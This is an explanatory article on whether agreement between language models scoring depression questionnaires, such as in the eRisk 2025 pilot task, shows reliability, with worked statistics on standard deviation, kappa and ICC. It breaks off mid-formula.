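# Agreement between language models as a reliability check for automated clinical screening

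## How language models score clinical questionnaires, and why their agreement is checked

Automated clinical screening uses software to estimate how a person would score on a standard health questionnaire. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make this estimate from ordinary speech. Most of the research concerns depression. When someone describes poor sleep and a loss of interest in things, for example, the model gives a score for each symptom on the questionnaire. Often there are no confirmed scores to compare these with, so some developers give the same conversation to several models and treat similar scores as a sign that the screening is reliable.

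### Screening instruments and what a positive result means

A screening instrument is a standard questionnaire whose total score determines who gets further assessment. Each answer is given a number, called the item score, and a person screens positive if their total is at or above the cut-off. General practices use the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) more than any other screening instrument for depression. Respondents rate how often each of nine symptoms has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day".

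The PHQ-8 leaves out the ninth question, on thoughts of death or self-harm, and keeps the same cut-off of 10. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) used that cut-off in a telephone survey of 198,678 people in the United States. Much of the research on language models also uses the PHQ-8, so the scores in those studies include no item on suicide. The Beck Depression Inventory-II (BDI-II) is longer, and each of its items offers statements of increasing severity. In 2025, researchers measured the spread between models on these items.

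| Instrument | Items, each scored 0 to 3 | Total | Severity bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 | 8 | 0–24 | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 moderately severe, 20 severe |
| PHQ-9 | 9 | 0–27 | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 moderately severe, 20 severe |
| BDI-II | 21 | 0–63 | 0–13 minimal, 14–19 mild, 20–28 moderate, 29–63 severe |

*For the PHQ-8 and PHQ-9, each number marks the start of a band.*

A positive screen is not a diagnosis. *Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) defines screening as using a cut-off score to sort people not already identified as possibly depressed, then assessing those above it to establish whether they meet the criteria for major depression. The clinician who makes that assessment also has to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania, none of which the total score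 reflects.

*The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) tested the questionnaire as a measure of depression severity. Mental health professionals who did not know the questionnaire results interviewed 580 primary care patients by telephone and found major depression in 41 of them. A score of 10 or more counted as a positive screen. Sensitivity, the share of people with the condition who screen positive, was 88% (36 of 41). Specificity, the share of people without the condition who screen negative, was also 88% (472 of 539). The other 67 patients without major depression screened positive, so only about a third of the 103 patients who screened positive had major depression. Of those 67, 34 had a depressive disorder that fell short of major depression and 33 had no depressive disorder.

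Both percentages depend on the cut-off. Raising it to 15 in the same sample lowered sensitivity to 68% and increased specificity to 95%. Researchers therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which covers all cut-offs. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The PHQ-9 had an AUC of 0.95.

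The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not reflect a tendency to score everybody too high. If every total in this sample were five points higher, the AUC would still be 0.95, but the cut-off of 10 would flag everyone who had originally scored 5 or more. That group includes 40 of the 41 people with major depression and 183 of the 539 without it, up from 67.

Accuracy also depends on the criterion, the standard against which researchers check the scores. Negeri and colleagues pooled 100 studies of the PHQ-9 with 44,503 participants. When the criterion was a semi-structured interview, a format designed for trained clinicians, sensitivity and specificity were both 0.85 at a cut-off of 10. When it was a fully structured interview, which needs no clinical judgement, sensitivity was lower by a median of 21 percentage points across cut-offs. Studies of language models often use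 the person's own questionnaire as the criterion, so a model that reproduced every PHQ-9 total exactly would still repeat the questionnaire's false alarms and missed cases.

### From a conversation to a total score

In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) gave a language model prompts that each contained an interview transcript, an instruction (for example, to complete the PHQ-8 on the participant's behalf), one of the eight questions and the answer options. Lin's program recorded the probability that the model gave to each option and turned those probabilities into an item score. It repeated this for all eight questions, added up the item scores and compared the total with a cutoff of 10.

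Developers have to choose how to turn a model's probabilities into a score. If a model gives the answers 0, 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, taking the most likely answer yields an item score of 0, while taking the average weighted by probability yields 1.4. A developer can also skip the items and ask for the total directly, but this is usually less accurate. Kebe, Girard and colleagues, in *LLAMADRS*, tested 25 open models on a 60-point depression scale. With Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the better models, the average error was 5.5 points when they asked for the total and 3.8 when they asked for each item separately and added up the scores themselves.

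For this reason, "the model's score" means little without an account of how it was obtained. It is more useful to refer to the rater, which is whatever produces the scores. A rater can be a clinician, or a language model together with its prompt, answer format and scoring rule.

### Transcripts, interviews and notes

Many published tests give the model a finished transcript. Comparing models is simplest this way, since they can all receive the same text. Kebe and colleagues, for example, used 541 interviews from inpatient psychiatric care. Trained research assistants spent about half an hour with each patient, working through the Montgomery–Åsberg Depression Rating Scale, which has ten items scored from 0 to 6.

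A model can also conduct the interview and then score it. Lin used 86 interviews conducted by an autonomous animated interviewer, but separate language models scored them afterwards from automatic transcripts. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, used a separate model to estimate people's PHQ-9 totals from their first week of conversation with Ash, an AI mental health app. These conversations were less structured than Lin's interviews.

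When software asks the questions, errors can arise before scoring begins. In *The psychiatric interview*, Nordgaard, Sass and Parnas (2012) describe a 27-year-old man who was interviewed twice. In a structured interview, he said no when asked whether he had ever had thoughts put into his head, and the interview as a whole pointed to major depression. In a conversational interview on another occasion, he eventually said that God sent him some of his thoughts, and his condition looked much more like a schizophrenia spectrum disorder. Many raters could have read the structured transcript and agreed on depression. Using a second model to rescore an existing transcript has the same limitation, because it tests the scoring but not the interview.

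The third kind of input is clinical notes, in which a clinician has already chosen what to record and put it in professional language. In *Measuring Depression Severity With Clinical Global Impression–Severity Scale Scores From Clinical Notes*, Li, Zirikly and colleagues had three psychiatrists and two models rate 77 such notes on a seven-point scale of overall severity. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched the psychiatrists' average rating at least as closely as the psychiatrists matched one another. Meta's Llama 4 did less well with the same prompt. GPT-4o's agreement with the psychiatrists was clearly weaker on the shorter half of the notes, which gave raters less information to score.

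### Missing labels and the second model

Researchers call the known criterion score for a case its label. They arrange to have labels for a study, but a service in daily use often has few. Tieleman and colleagues point out that language from a formal assessment usually comes with a score already, so an automated estimate mostly duplicates it. Automated estimates are most useful where no one has done an assessment, but those cases have no label to check the estimate against.

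The labels a service does collect come from an unrepresentative group of patients. Tieleman and colleagues cite eight remote health studies, with more than 100,000 participants in all, in which people stayed for a median of 5.5 days. They also cite evidence that participants who are more depressed drop out earlier, and that people who are not improving stop filling in the PHQ-9 sooner than people who are. A developer who checked a model only against completed questionnaires would therefore test it on too few patients who are more depressed or not improving. Clinics do not fill this gap, because fewer than one in five mental health providers build standard measurement into their practice, according to figures that Li and colleagues quote.

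The traditional remedy is to have a second clinician rate the same case independently. If the two ratings differ widely, the score depends too much on who gave it. But clinicians' time is expensive, and so is the training that makes their ratings comparable. The research assistants in Kebe and colleagues' interviews received supervision and calibration, and had to reach a set level of agreement before they could rate alone, but each interview still had only one human rater. The collection holds 5,804 human ratings, and the 25 models produced more than 400,000.

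Those numbers are why a second model is appealing. It doesn't require scheduling or calibration meetings, and a developer can run it on every case instead of a sample. But a second clinician is a useful check because they could make different mistakes from the first. A second model is a fair substitute only to the extent that it, too, could make different mistakes from the first model.

### The same problem with human raters

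Psychiatrists once had similar trouble agreeing with each other. In early studies, beginning in 1949, two psychiatrists agreed on a patient's diagnosis barely more often than expected by chance, according to *The Development of the Feighner Criteria*, a history of the reforms that followed. Figures published in 1961 also put schizophrenia admissions to American state mental hospitals at about five times the British rate in most age groups, as Cooper and Sartorius (2003) recall in *Remembering Robert Kendell*. Both had worked on the US–UK Diagnostic Project, which began in 1966 to find out whether this gap came from differences in the patients or in how psychiatrists diagnosed them.

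In 1971 Robert Kendell and colleagues reported showing videotaped interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, to large audiences of psychiatrists in both countries. For some of the patients, the American and British diagnoses differed sharply. The American concept of schizophrenia included part of what British psychiatrists regarded as depressive illness, and substantial parts of what they regarded as mania, neurotic illness and personality disorder. Because both audiences watched the same tapes, the difference had to come from the psychiatrists. Comparing American psychiatrists only with one another would not have revealed it, however closely they agreed.

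Psychiatrists responded with written rules. In the 1970s a group at Washington University in St. Louis published specific criteria for 15 disorders. The official American manual offered only general descriptions at the time, as the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer later wrote. Its third edition, DSM-III, adopted explicit criteria in 1980. Interviews also changed, because the US–UK project had shown that a standard interview combined with shared criteria could reduce the differences between the two countries. Spitzer, a leading figure behind DSM-III, went further. According to Nordgaard and colleagues, he argued that inexpensive, naïve raters who kept to fixed questions could do the job more reliably than clinicians, who were costly and inconsistent. A similar case is now made for language models.

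The reformers put agreement first. According to *Rethinking psychiatric symptoms*, the DSM-III task force hoped that better agreement would later lead to validation, which tests whether a diagnosis picks out a real condition.

Even agreement between clinicians has been inconsistent. In the field trials for DSM-5, the manual's fifth edition, depression had a kappa of only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, gave written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries and found that two doctors chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. In the depression case, 88% of the diagnoses matched the one that senior specialists had settled on beforehand, compared with only 37% in one of the schizophrenia cases. A second clinician is therefore a better check on some judgements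 than on others, and the level of agreement for one condition is a poor guide to the level for another.

The PHQ-9 grew out of this movement, and Spitzer co-wrote it. Its nine items are the nine DSM-IV criteria for major depression, and the patient can fill it in alone, so no clinician's judgement enters the score. When a language model completes the form from a conversation, the score again depends on a rater. Lin draws the same comparison with the 1971 study and asks how much a decision about further assessment should depend on the software that reads the interview.

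Developers who rely on agreement between models infer first that the screening is reliable, and then that a service can use it with less human checking. The first inference holds only if the scores also distinguish between patients, since models that gave every patient a 1 on every item would agree perfectly but be useless for screening. The second also requires the scores the models agree on to be correct, because a clinic that withdraws its reviewers is relying on them.

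## The spread of scores on one item

The simplest way to check agreement is to look at one item at a time. For example, several models score the same person's sleep problems, and the developer calculates how far apart the scores are. The usual measure is the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance between a score and the average. In 2025 a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology applied it to a whole depression questionnaire and found some of the smallest spreads on symptoms the models were told not to ask about.

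### Calculating the standard deviation

Suppose four models score one person on one item and give 1, 1, 1 and 2. The mean is 1.25, so three scores lie 0.25 below it and one lies 0.75 above it. The squares of these distances (0.0625 three times and 0.5625 once) add up to 0.75. Dividing by the number of scores, four, gives the variance, 0.1875. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, 0.43. For n scores x₁ to xₙ with mean x̄, the formula is:

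SD = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / n ]

| Four models' scores | Mean | SD, dividing by n | SD, dividing by n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.25 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.50 | 1.12 | 1.29 |
| 0, 0, 3, 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.73 |

The population formula for the standard deviation divides by n and describes the spread of these four scores only. On an item scored 0 to 3, its maximum is 1.50, which occurs when two models score 0 and two score 3. The sample formula divides by n − 1 instead, treating the four models as a sample to estimate the spread among models more generally. With four models, its result is about 15% larger.

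That difference matters when a developer sets a limit. If the limit is 0.5 and one model differs from the other three by one point, the spread is below the limit with the population formula and exactly at the limit with the sample formula. A developer can easily use the wrong formula because two of the most common Python libraries differ, with NumPy dividing by n by default and pandas by n − 1. All the calculations below use the population formula.

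The standard deviation treats every one-point difference alike. Scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 have the same spread as 1, 1, 1 and 2, but on an item about suicidal thoughts, 0 means none and 1 means some. With a limit of 0.5, the first set would count as agreement even though only one of the four models had recorded suicidal thoughts.

### The eRisk 2025 pilot task

The Georgia Tech team calculated its spreads while taking part in eRisk, an annual competition series on detecting mental health risks from text. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes that year's pilot task. Each team's software interviewed 12 simulated people, or personas, then estimated each persona's BDI-II total and identified up to four main symptoms. The personas ran on ChatGPT with detailed instructions about their life history, way of speaking and symptoms. They could not diagnose themselves,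 so the software had to work out their condition from ordinary conversation.

Three clinical psychologists helped to design the personas, interviewed early versions of them and agreed on a reference total for each. The organisers gave the teams no labelled examples and kept these totals back until the competition was over. Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *TalkDep*, later published them:

| Severity in the competition | Band | Personas' reference totals |
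|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0–9 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Mild | 10–18 | 12, 13, 15 |
| Moderate | 19–29 | 22, 23, 28 |
| Severe | 30–63 | 35, 38, 40 |

The average is 20.3. The bands differ slightly from the standard BDI-II bands, which would class the personas with totals of 12 and 13 as minimal.

*DS@GT at eRisk 2025* (Miyaguchi, Guecha and colleagues, 2025) describes the Georgia Tech entry, which used four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four received the same prompt, which asked them to hold a friendly conversation and cover the themes of the questionnaire without asking directly about depression. After every turn, the model also had to give a score and a reason for each of the 21 items, a total, a severity label and its confidence in that label. Conversations averaged about 11 turns. The personas were available only through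 the ChatGPT website, so team members copied every message across by hand, which took about eight hours.

The team had no correct answers to compare against, so it measured how consistent the models were. For each item, it calculated the standard deviation of the four models' scores and reported the average.

| Item, as named in the results | Average SD between models |
|---|---|
| Loss of libido | about 0.04 |
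| Suicidal thoughts | about 0.05 |
| Punishment feelings | about 0.08 |
| Weight loss, crying, fatigue, loss of pleasure, sleep changes | between 0.15 and 0.50 |
| Past failure | about 0.62 |
| Indecisiveness | about 0.65 |
| Worthlessness/appearance | about 0.67 |
| Agitation | about 0.68 |
| Appetite changes | about 0.70 |

Miyaguchi and colleagues set a reference line at a spread of 0.5. Twelve of the 21 items (57%) fell below it, which they took as a sign of generally acceptable reliability for most of the questionnaire. They advised particular caution with the items that had the most spread, which might need clinical oversight or information beyond the text of a conversation. They called 0.5 a useful benchmark but did not base it on a clinical standard or on how such a spread would affect the total score.

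An average can also hide the cases that most need attention. If the models split 1, 1, 2, 2 on all 12 personas, the average spread for the item is 0.5. It is also 0.5 if they agree on eight personas and split 0, 0, 3, 3 on the other four. In the second case, the models disagree as much as possible on a third of the personas, but the item's average is still on the reference line. A service that relied on this check would need the spread for each person as well as the average for each item.

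### Agreement on symptoms the models did not ask about

According to Miyaguchi and colleagues, the models probably agreed on libido, suicidal thoughts and punishment feelings because people express these symptoms relatively unambiguously. The prompt may be another reason. In it, the team told the models not to probe for suicidal thoughts, weight loss or loss of libido, and to score these above 0 only if the persona mentioned or strongly implied them. The team also told the models to score any of the 21 items 0 if they had no information about it.

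If a persona never mentions suicide and no model asks, all four models give 0 and the standard deviation is zero. The standard deviation is also zero if all four ask and the persona says no each time, but only this second result is evidence about the persona.

The numbers fit the prompt-based explanation well. Suppose the four models gave identical scores for 11 personas, and one model differed from the rest by a single point on the twelfth. The average spread would be 0.43 divided by 12, or 0.036, which is the smallest value above zero that 12 personas can produce. The reported spread for libido is about 0.04. Models that disagreed so much about appetite are unlikely to have matched this closely on libido unless nearly all the scores were 0.

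The other items fit this explanation less well. Weight loss was also off limits, but its spread was larger, possibly because the team allowed the models to infer it from changes in appetite, the item on which they disagreed most. Punishment feelings had a spread of only 0.08, even though the team placed no special restriction on them. A model with about 11 turns to cover 21 items could easily have missed the subject, and the rule about missing information would then have produced zeros again. Counting how often each symptom came up in the 48 conversations would show whether this happened.

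Elsewhere in the paper, Miyaguchi and colleagues did recognise the effect of the instructions. When they compared which symptoms each model listed as most prominent, the models differed more on suicidal thoughts and loss of interest in sex than on common symptoms such as tiredness. They thought this was probably because the prompt discouraged the models from probing sensitive issues.

If a clinic sent only the high-spread items to a clinician, the clinician would recheck appetite and indecisiveness but not the software's zero for suicidal thoughts. A simple improvement would be to give the model a separate answer for "not discussed", so that a 0 always means the symptom is absent.

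More than one team scored unknown symptoms as 0. *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (Marmol-Romero, Garcia-Vega and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came first in the pilot task, whose prompt also instructed the model to give a 0 when it could not score a symptom reliably. This convention also lowers totals, as Gong and Guecha (2026) noted about the Georgia Tech team's next system in *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026*.

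### Items from an older questionnaire

Some of the disagreement may have come from the questionnaire in the prompt. Miyaguchi and colleagues list the 21 BDI-II symptoms correctly in their paper, but the item texts they gave the models come largely from the original Beck Depression Inventory, which the BDI-II replaced in 1996. Their results therefore include weight loss, which the BDI-II dropped. The prompt also included an item on health worries, which the BDI-II dropped too, and omitted difficulty concentrating, which is a BDI-II item.

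Two of the five items with the most spread had labels that did not match their answer options. The prompt labelled one item "Worthlessness (Body Image)", but its options were all about looks, from feeling no less attractive than before to believing that one looks ugly. The other was labelled "Agitation/Irritation", but its options dealt only with irritation. If a persona felt worthless but had no worries about their appearance, one model could reasonably score the label and another the options, so they would disagree even if they understood the persona in the same way. Appetite and indecisiveness had no such mismatch, so mismatched labels can explain only part of the spread.

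The missing item creates a different problem. The *TalkDep* page in the documentation for PatientHub, a software library of simulated patients, profiles a persona called Alex, whose reference total is 15. Difficulty concentrating is the first of Alex's three main symptoms. Four models could have agreed on every item in the Georgia Tech prompt without giving Alex any points for that symptom.

Alex's profile also shows why the team could not use even the reference totals to work out which item scores were right. It gives difficulty concentrating and irritability a severity of 1 each and sleep problems a severity of 2, but does not assign the other 11 of its 15 points to any symptom. A researcher can check a model's total for Alex against 15, but the profile gives no correct score for most of the items.

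### Separate conversations

Each model in the Georgia Tech study interviewed the personas itself, so no two models scored the same text. A difference between two scores could come from how the models judged the evidence, what they asked, or how the persona answered. The persona's answers also varied because the ChatGPT website sometimes offered two very different replies, and a team member had to choose one.

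The conversations differed in length. Claude's messages averaged 169 words, compared with 40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the personas seem to have written more in response. They wrote about 30,700 words to Claude and between 17,000 and 20,200 to each of the other models. Claude also gave the highest total scores. When a model has to score unmentioned symptoms as 0, a persona that writes more has more chances to say something that earns a point, so Claude's interviewing may have raised its scores.

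Interviewing cannot fully explain the differences in scores, though. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash received almost the same amount of text from the personas, about 137 and 141 words per turn, but GPT-4o's average total score was about half that of the Gemini models. Either the two models drew out different information in about the same number of words, or they scored similar information differently.

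A developer can separate these effects by having all the models score one set of transcripts, as Lin did with the PHQ-8, and then having one model score transcripts from several interviewers. This is easier if the software already separates interviewing from scoring. In the system that Marmol-Romero and colleagues built, one copy of a small Llama model talked to the persona, and another read the conversation and updated the symptom scores. They report no comparison of scoring models, but replacing the second copy with another model would provide one.

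### How small item spreads add up

A spread of 0.5 on each item matters mainly through its effect on the total score, which determines who qualifies for further assessment. That effect depends on whether the same models score high on every item.

Suppose two models give a person 1 on all 21 items and the other two give 2. The standard deviation is 0.5 on every item. The totals are 21, 21, 42 and 42, with a standard deviation of 10.5, and the standard BDI-II bands class the first two as moderate depression and the last two as severe. If the models still split 1, 1, 2, 2 on every item, but the pair giving the higher score is random each time, most of the differences cancel out and the totals end up close together.

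The variance of the total is the sum of the item variances plus twice the sum of the covariances, which measure how far the models' deviations on one item go along with their deviations on another. If every item has the same standard deviation s, there are k items, and the average correlation between the deviations on different items is r, then:

SD of the total = s × √[ k × (1 + (k − 1) × r) ]

The table shows the result for s = 0.5. A correlation of 0 means that the deviations are unrelated from item to item, and a correlation of 1 means that each model deviates in the same direction and by the same amount on every item.

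| Average correlation | BDI-II, 21 items | PHQ-8, 8 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 0.1 | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 0.3 | 6.1 points | 2.5 points |
| 1 | 10.5 points | 4.0 points |

Even a weak tendency to score high or low on every item greatly widens the spread of the total on a long questionnaire. On the BDI-II, an average correlation of 0.1 between items nearly doubles it. An item-by-item check cannot detect this, because the item spreads are identical in every row.

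The average totals in the Georgia Tech study suggest that each model leaned in a consistent direction. Miyaguchi and colleagues report averages of about 11 for GPT-4o, 22 for the Gemini models and 28 for Claude. The standard deviation of the four averages is about 6.1 points, counting both Gemini models as 22. If every item had a spread of 0.5 and the deviations were unrelated across both items and personas, averaging over 12 personas would have reduced the spread of the totals from 2.3 points to about 0.7.

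The team correctly suspected that the Gemini average was closest to the truth. GPT-4o averaged about 9 points below the reference average of 20.3, Claude about 8 points above it, and the Gemini models about 2 points above it. The models' own confidence would not have helped the team choose between them, since Claude's averaged 0.96 and GPT-4o's 0.90, though their average totals were 17 points apart.

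### Totals and labels from the same model

The totals also contained arithmetic errors. The team asked each model to add up its own item scores after every turn, then checked the sums.

| Model | Correct sums | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 0.9 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 1.3 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 2.6 points |

These errors are too small to explain a 17-point gap between two models' averages, but they could easily move a person across a cut-off. A line of code can add up the items without these errors, so there is no reason to leave this step to a model, even though newer models may well be better at it.

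Miyaguchi and colleagues offer a second kind of evidence for consistency. They converted the models' severity labels into numbers, from 0 for "uncertain" to 6 for "extreme", and compared them with the BDI totals. The R² was 0.91, meaning a straight line based on the labels accounted for 91% of the variation in the totals. They took this as confirmation that the classification was reliable.

But the same model produced both the label and the total in each pair, and the prompt listed score ranges for the labels, such as 11 to 16 for mild and 21 to 30 for moderate. A high R² therefore shows mainly that the models followed the list. Suppose GPT-4o gave a persona a total of 11 and the label "mild", while Claude gave the same persona 28 and "moderate". The fitted line predicts about 9 for mild and 27 for moderate, so both results would lie close to it and help keep the R² high, even though they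 are 17 points apart.

### The official results

The organisers scored each run, meaning one complete set of estimates for the 12 personas, against the clinicians' totals. One measure was the share of personas whose estimated total fell in the correct severity band. Another was closeness, calculated by subtracting the error from 63, the highest possible total, dividing by 63 and averaging over the personas. A closeness of 0.89 therefore means an average error of about 7 points. The third was the share of the main symptoms that the run identified. The Georgia Tech team submitted four runs, and Parapar and colleagues give these results:

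| Georgia Tech run | Correct severity band | Closeness | Average error | Main symptoms found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 0.83 | 10.7 points | 12% |
| 1 | 50% | 0.89 | 6.9 points | 27% |
| 2 | 33% | 0.86 | 8.8 points | 29% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.84 | 10.1 points | 25% |

The best run put six of the 12 personas in the correct severity band, and the team finished second of five. The winning team's best runs put eight in the correct band and had an average error of 4.4 points, with conversations about a third as long.

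The team's paper does not match the run numbers to the models, but the best run, with an average error of 6.9 points, probably came from one of the Gemini models. A run's average error cannot be smaller than the gap between its average total and the reference average, and that gap is about 9 points for GPT-4o and 8 for Claude. Before the organisers released the reference totals, the team could not have told from the spread between the models which run to trust.

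A closeness of 0.83 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a program that skipped the interviews and gave every persona a total of 20 would have scored the same. It would have put three of the 12 personas in the correct band.

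## Agreement, repeatability, reliability and validity

A small spread between models' scores shows that the models agree. Miyaguchi and colleagues took the small spread as a sign of reliability, but in measurement research agreement and reliability are separate properties, and neither guarantees a correct score.

| Property | What it means in automated screening |
|---|---|
| Inter-model agreement | Different models give the same people matching scores or decisions |
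| Repeatability | One model gives matching scores when it runs again on the same input |
| Reliability | Scores tell people apart despite measurement error, including error from changing the rater |
| Validity | Scores measure the intended condition |

Researchers often use "agreement", "repeatability" and "reliability" interchangeably. Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018) found in *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* that people who came to them for statistical advice were often unclear about how agreement differs from reliability, although this difference determines which statistic they need.

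Scores can have any of these properties without the next one in the table. Suppose two models each score the same person's sleep problems three times. One gives 0, 1 and 2, and the other gives 2, 0 and 1. Both average 1, so a developer who compares the averages finds perfect agreement, even though neither model is repeatable. A model that gives everyone a 1 on every run is perfectly repeatable but not reliable. A program that counted the words in each transcript would reliably separate talkative people from quiet ones, but its count would not be a valid measure of depression.

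Repeatability is the easiest of the four to achieve. Many models have a temperature setting, which controls how random their answers are, and lowering it makes repeated runs more alike. Kishore (2026) points out in *How many prompts, models, and runs?* that this does not address differences between models or prompts. Repeatability applies only to fixed conditions. According to the University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, the British Standards Institution defined it in 1979 as the variability between measurements by the same operator in the same laboratory. For a language model, the equivalent conditions are the same model version, prompt and settings, but companies sometimes update their models without notice.

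### Percent agreement and weighted kappa

Suppose Model 1 scores three people 0, 1 and 2 on an item, and Model 2 scores them 1, 2 and 3. They put the people in the same order, but Model 2 is always one point higher. Whether this counts as good agreement depends on the statistic:

| Statistic | Result |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% |
| Kappa, unweighted | −0.29 |
| Kappa, linear weights | 0.18 |
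| Kappa, quadratic weights | 0.57 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.67 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 |

Percent agreement is the number of people who receive the same score from both models, divided by the number of people. Here nobody does.

Kappa corrects for the matches that would occur by chance. If Pₒ is the observed share of matches and Pₑ is the share expected if each model kept its own mix of scores but assigned them at random, then:

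κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

In the example, Pₒ is 0 and Pₑ is 2/9, so kappa is negative, which means the models agree less often than they would by chance.

Unweighted kappa treats a one-point difference as harshly as a three-point difference. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. On an item scored 0 to 3, the credit for a pair of scores i and j is:

w = 1 − (|i − j| / 3)ᵐ

A one-point difference receives a credit of 0.67 with linear weights (m = 1) and 0.89 with quadratic weights (m = 2). The formula for kappa stays the same, except that Pₒ and Pₑ become the observed and expected average credit.

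The choice of weights can change kappa considerably. In *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters*, Li, Gao and Yu (2023) recalculated the agreement between a radiologist and a reference standard on how 31 cases of liver metastasis had responded to treatment. Kappa was 0.57 without weights, 0.67 with linear weights and 0.75 with quadratic weights. They recommend reporting both weighted versions when some disagreements matter more than others. But like the standard deviation, both versions treat every one-point difference the same, which does not suit an item on suicidal thoughts.

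### Two forms of the intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between people. Its two main forms differ in whether they count a model's tendency to score high or low as error. If σ²ₚ is the variance between people, σ²ₘ the variance between the models' average scores and σ²ₑ the remaining variance, then:

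Consistency ICC = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₑ)

Absolute-agreement ICC = σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₘ + σ²ₑ)

In the example, the three people's average scores are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, so the variance between people is 1. The two models' average scores are 1 and 2, so the variance between models is 0.5. The residual variance is zero because the models differ by the same amount for every person. The consistency ICC is therefore 1 / 1 = 1.0, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67.

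If a score of 2 or more counted as having the symptom, Model 1 would flag only the third person, while Model 2 would flag the second as well. The effect is larger on a total score. If Model 2 were one point higher on all eight items of the PHQ-8, the second person could have a total of 8 from one model and 16 from the other, on either side of the cut-off of 10. The consistency ICC for the totals would still be 1.0. The consistency form is adequate for a service that fills a fixed number of places with the people who score highest, but a service that uses a cut-off needs the absolute-agreement form.

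Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, advise researchers to calculate both the consistency and absolute-agreement forms of the ICC, since a consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC indicates that some raters score systematically higher than others. Papers often label the consistency form ICC(3,1) or ICC(C,1) and the absolute-agreement form ICC(2,1) or ICC(A,1). Like the AUC, even the stricter absolute-agreement form does not detect a tendency to score everyone too high if all the models share it.

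A reader also needs to know whether an ICC describes one model's scores or the average of several. In *Evaluating large language models for abstract evaluation tasks*, Liu, Sezgin and Youngstrom (2026) had ChatGPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 160 conference abstracts, and reported an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.80 for the overall grade. That ICC describes the average of the three models' scores, and the equivalent for a single model is about 0.57. Models can also agree with each other but not with people. For ratings of the research's importance, the ICC was 0.76 between the models but only 0.04 between Gemini and the human reviewers.

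### Symptoms that few people have

Suppose two models record whether each of 20 people has a rare symptom. Both record it as absent in 18 people, and each records it as present in a different one of the other two. The table compares this with a common symptom on which the models also disagree about two people.

| | Rare symptom | Common symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Both models record it as present | 0 | 9 |
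| Only Model 1 does | 1 | 1 |
| Only Model 2 does | 1 | 1 |
| Both record it as absent | 18 | 9 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Average SD between models | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Kappa | −0.05 | 0.80 |

For the rare symptom, each model flags 5% of people. By chance, both would record it as present for 0.25% of people (0.05 × 0.05) and as absent for 90.25% (0.95 × 0.95). The expected agreement is therefore 90.5%, slightly more than the 90% observed. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

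The average spread is as low for the rare symptom as for the common one, but for the rare symptom it could hardly have been higher. If each model flags one person in 20, the average standard deviation cannot exceed 0.05, even if no two models ever flag the same person. Miyaguchi and colleagues reported a spread of about 0.05 for suicidal thoughts. When models almost always score an item 0, a spread of that size gives very little information about whether they can tell who has the symptom.

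The low kappa is weak evidence too, for the same reason. Changing one of the 40 ratings, so that Model 1 also flagged the person whom Model 2 flagged, would have raised kappa from −0.05 to 0.64. If neither model had flagged anyone, both kappa and the ICC would have been undefined (zero divided by zero). A sample with almost no variation between people cannot show whether the models can distinguish them, so testing that requires more people who have the symptom.

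Human raters run into the same problem. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* covers four pairs of raters who agreed on 88% to 100% of cases of schizoid personality disorder, but whose kappas ranged from 0.565 to 1. It favours another coefficient, AC1, which makes a smaller correction for chance when a condition is rare. In the example above, however, AC1 is higher for the rare symptom (0.89) than for the common one (0.80), even though the models never both recorded the rare symptom as present.

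A clearer solution is to report agreement on "present" and "absent" separately, as de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013), in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ*, recommend. If a is the number of people for whom both models record the symptom as present, d the number for whom both record it as absent, and b and c the numbers whom only one model flags, then:

Positive agreement = 2a / (2a + b + c)

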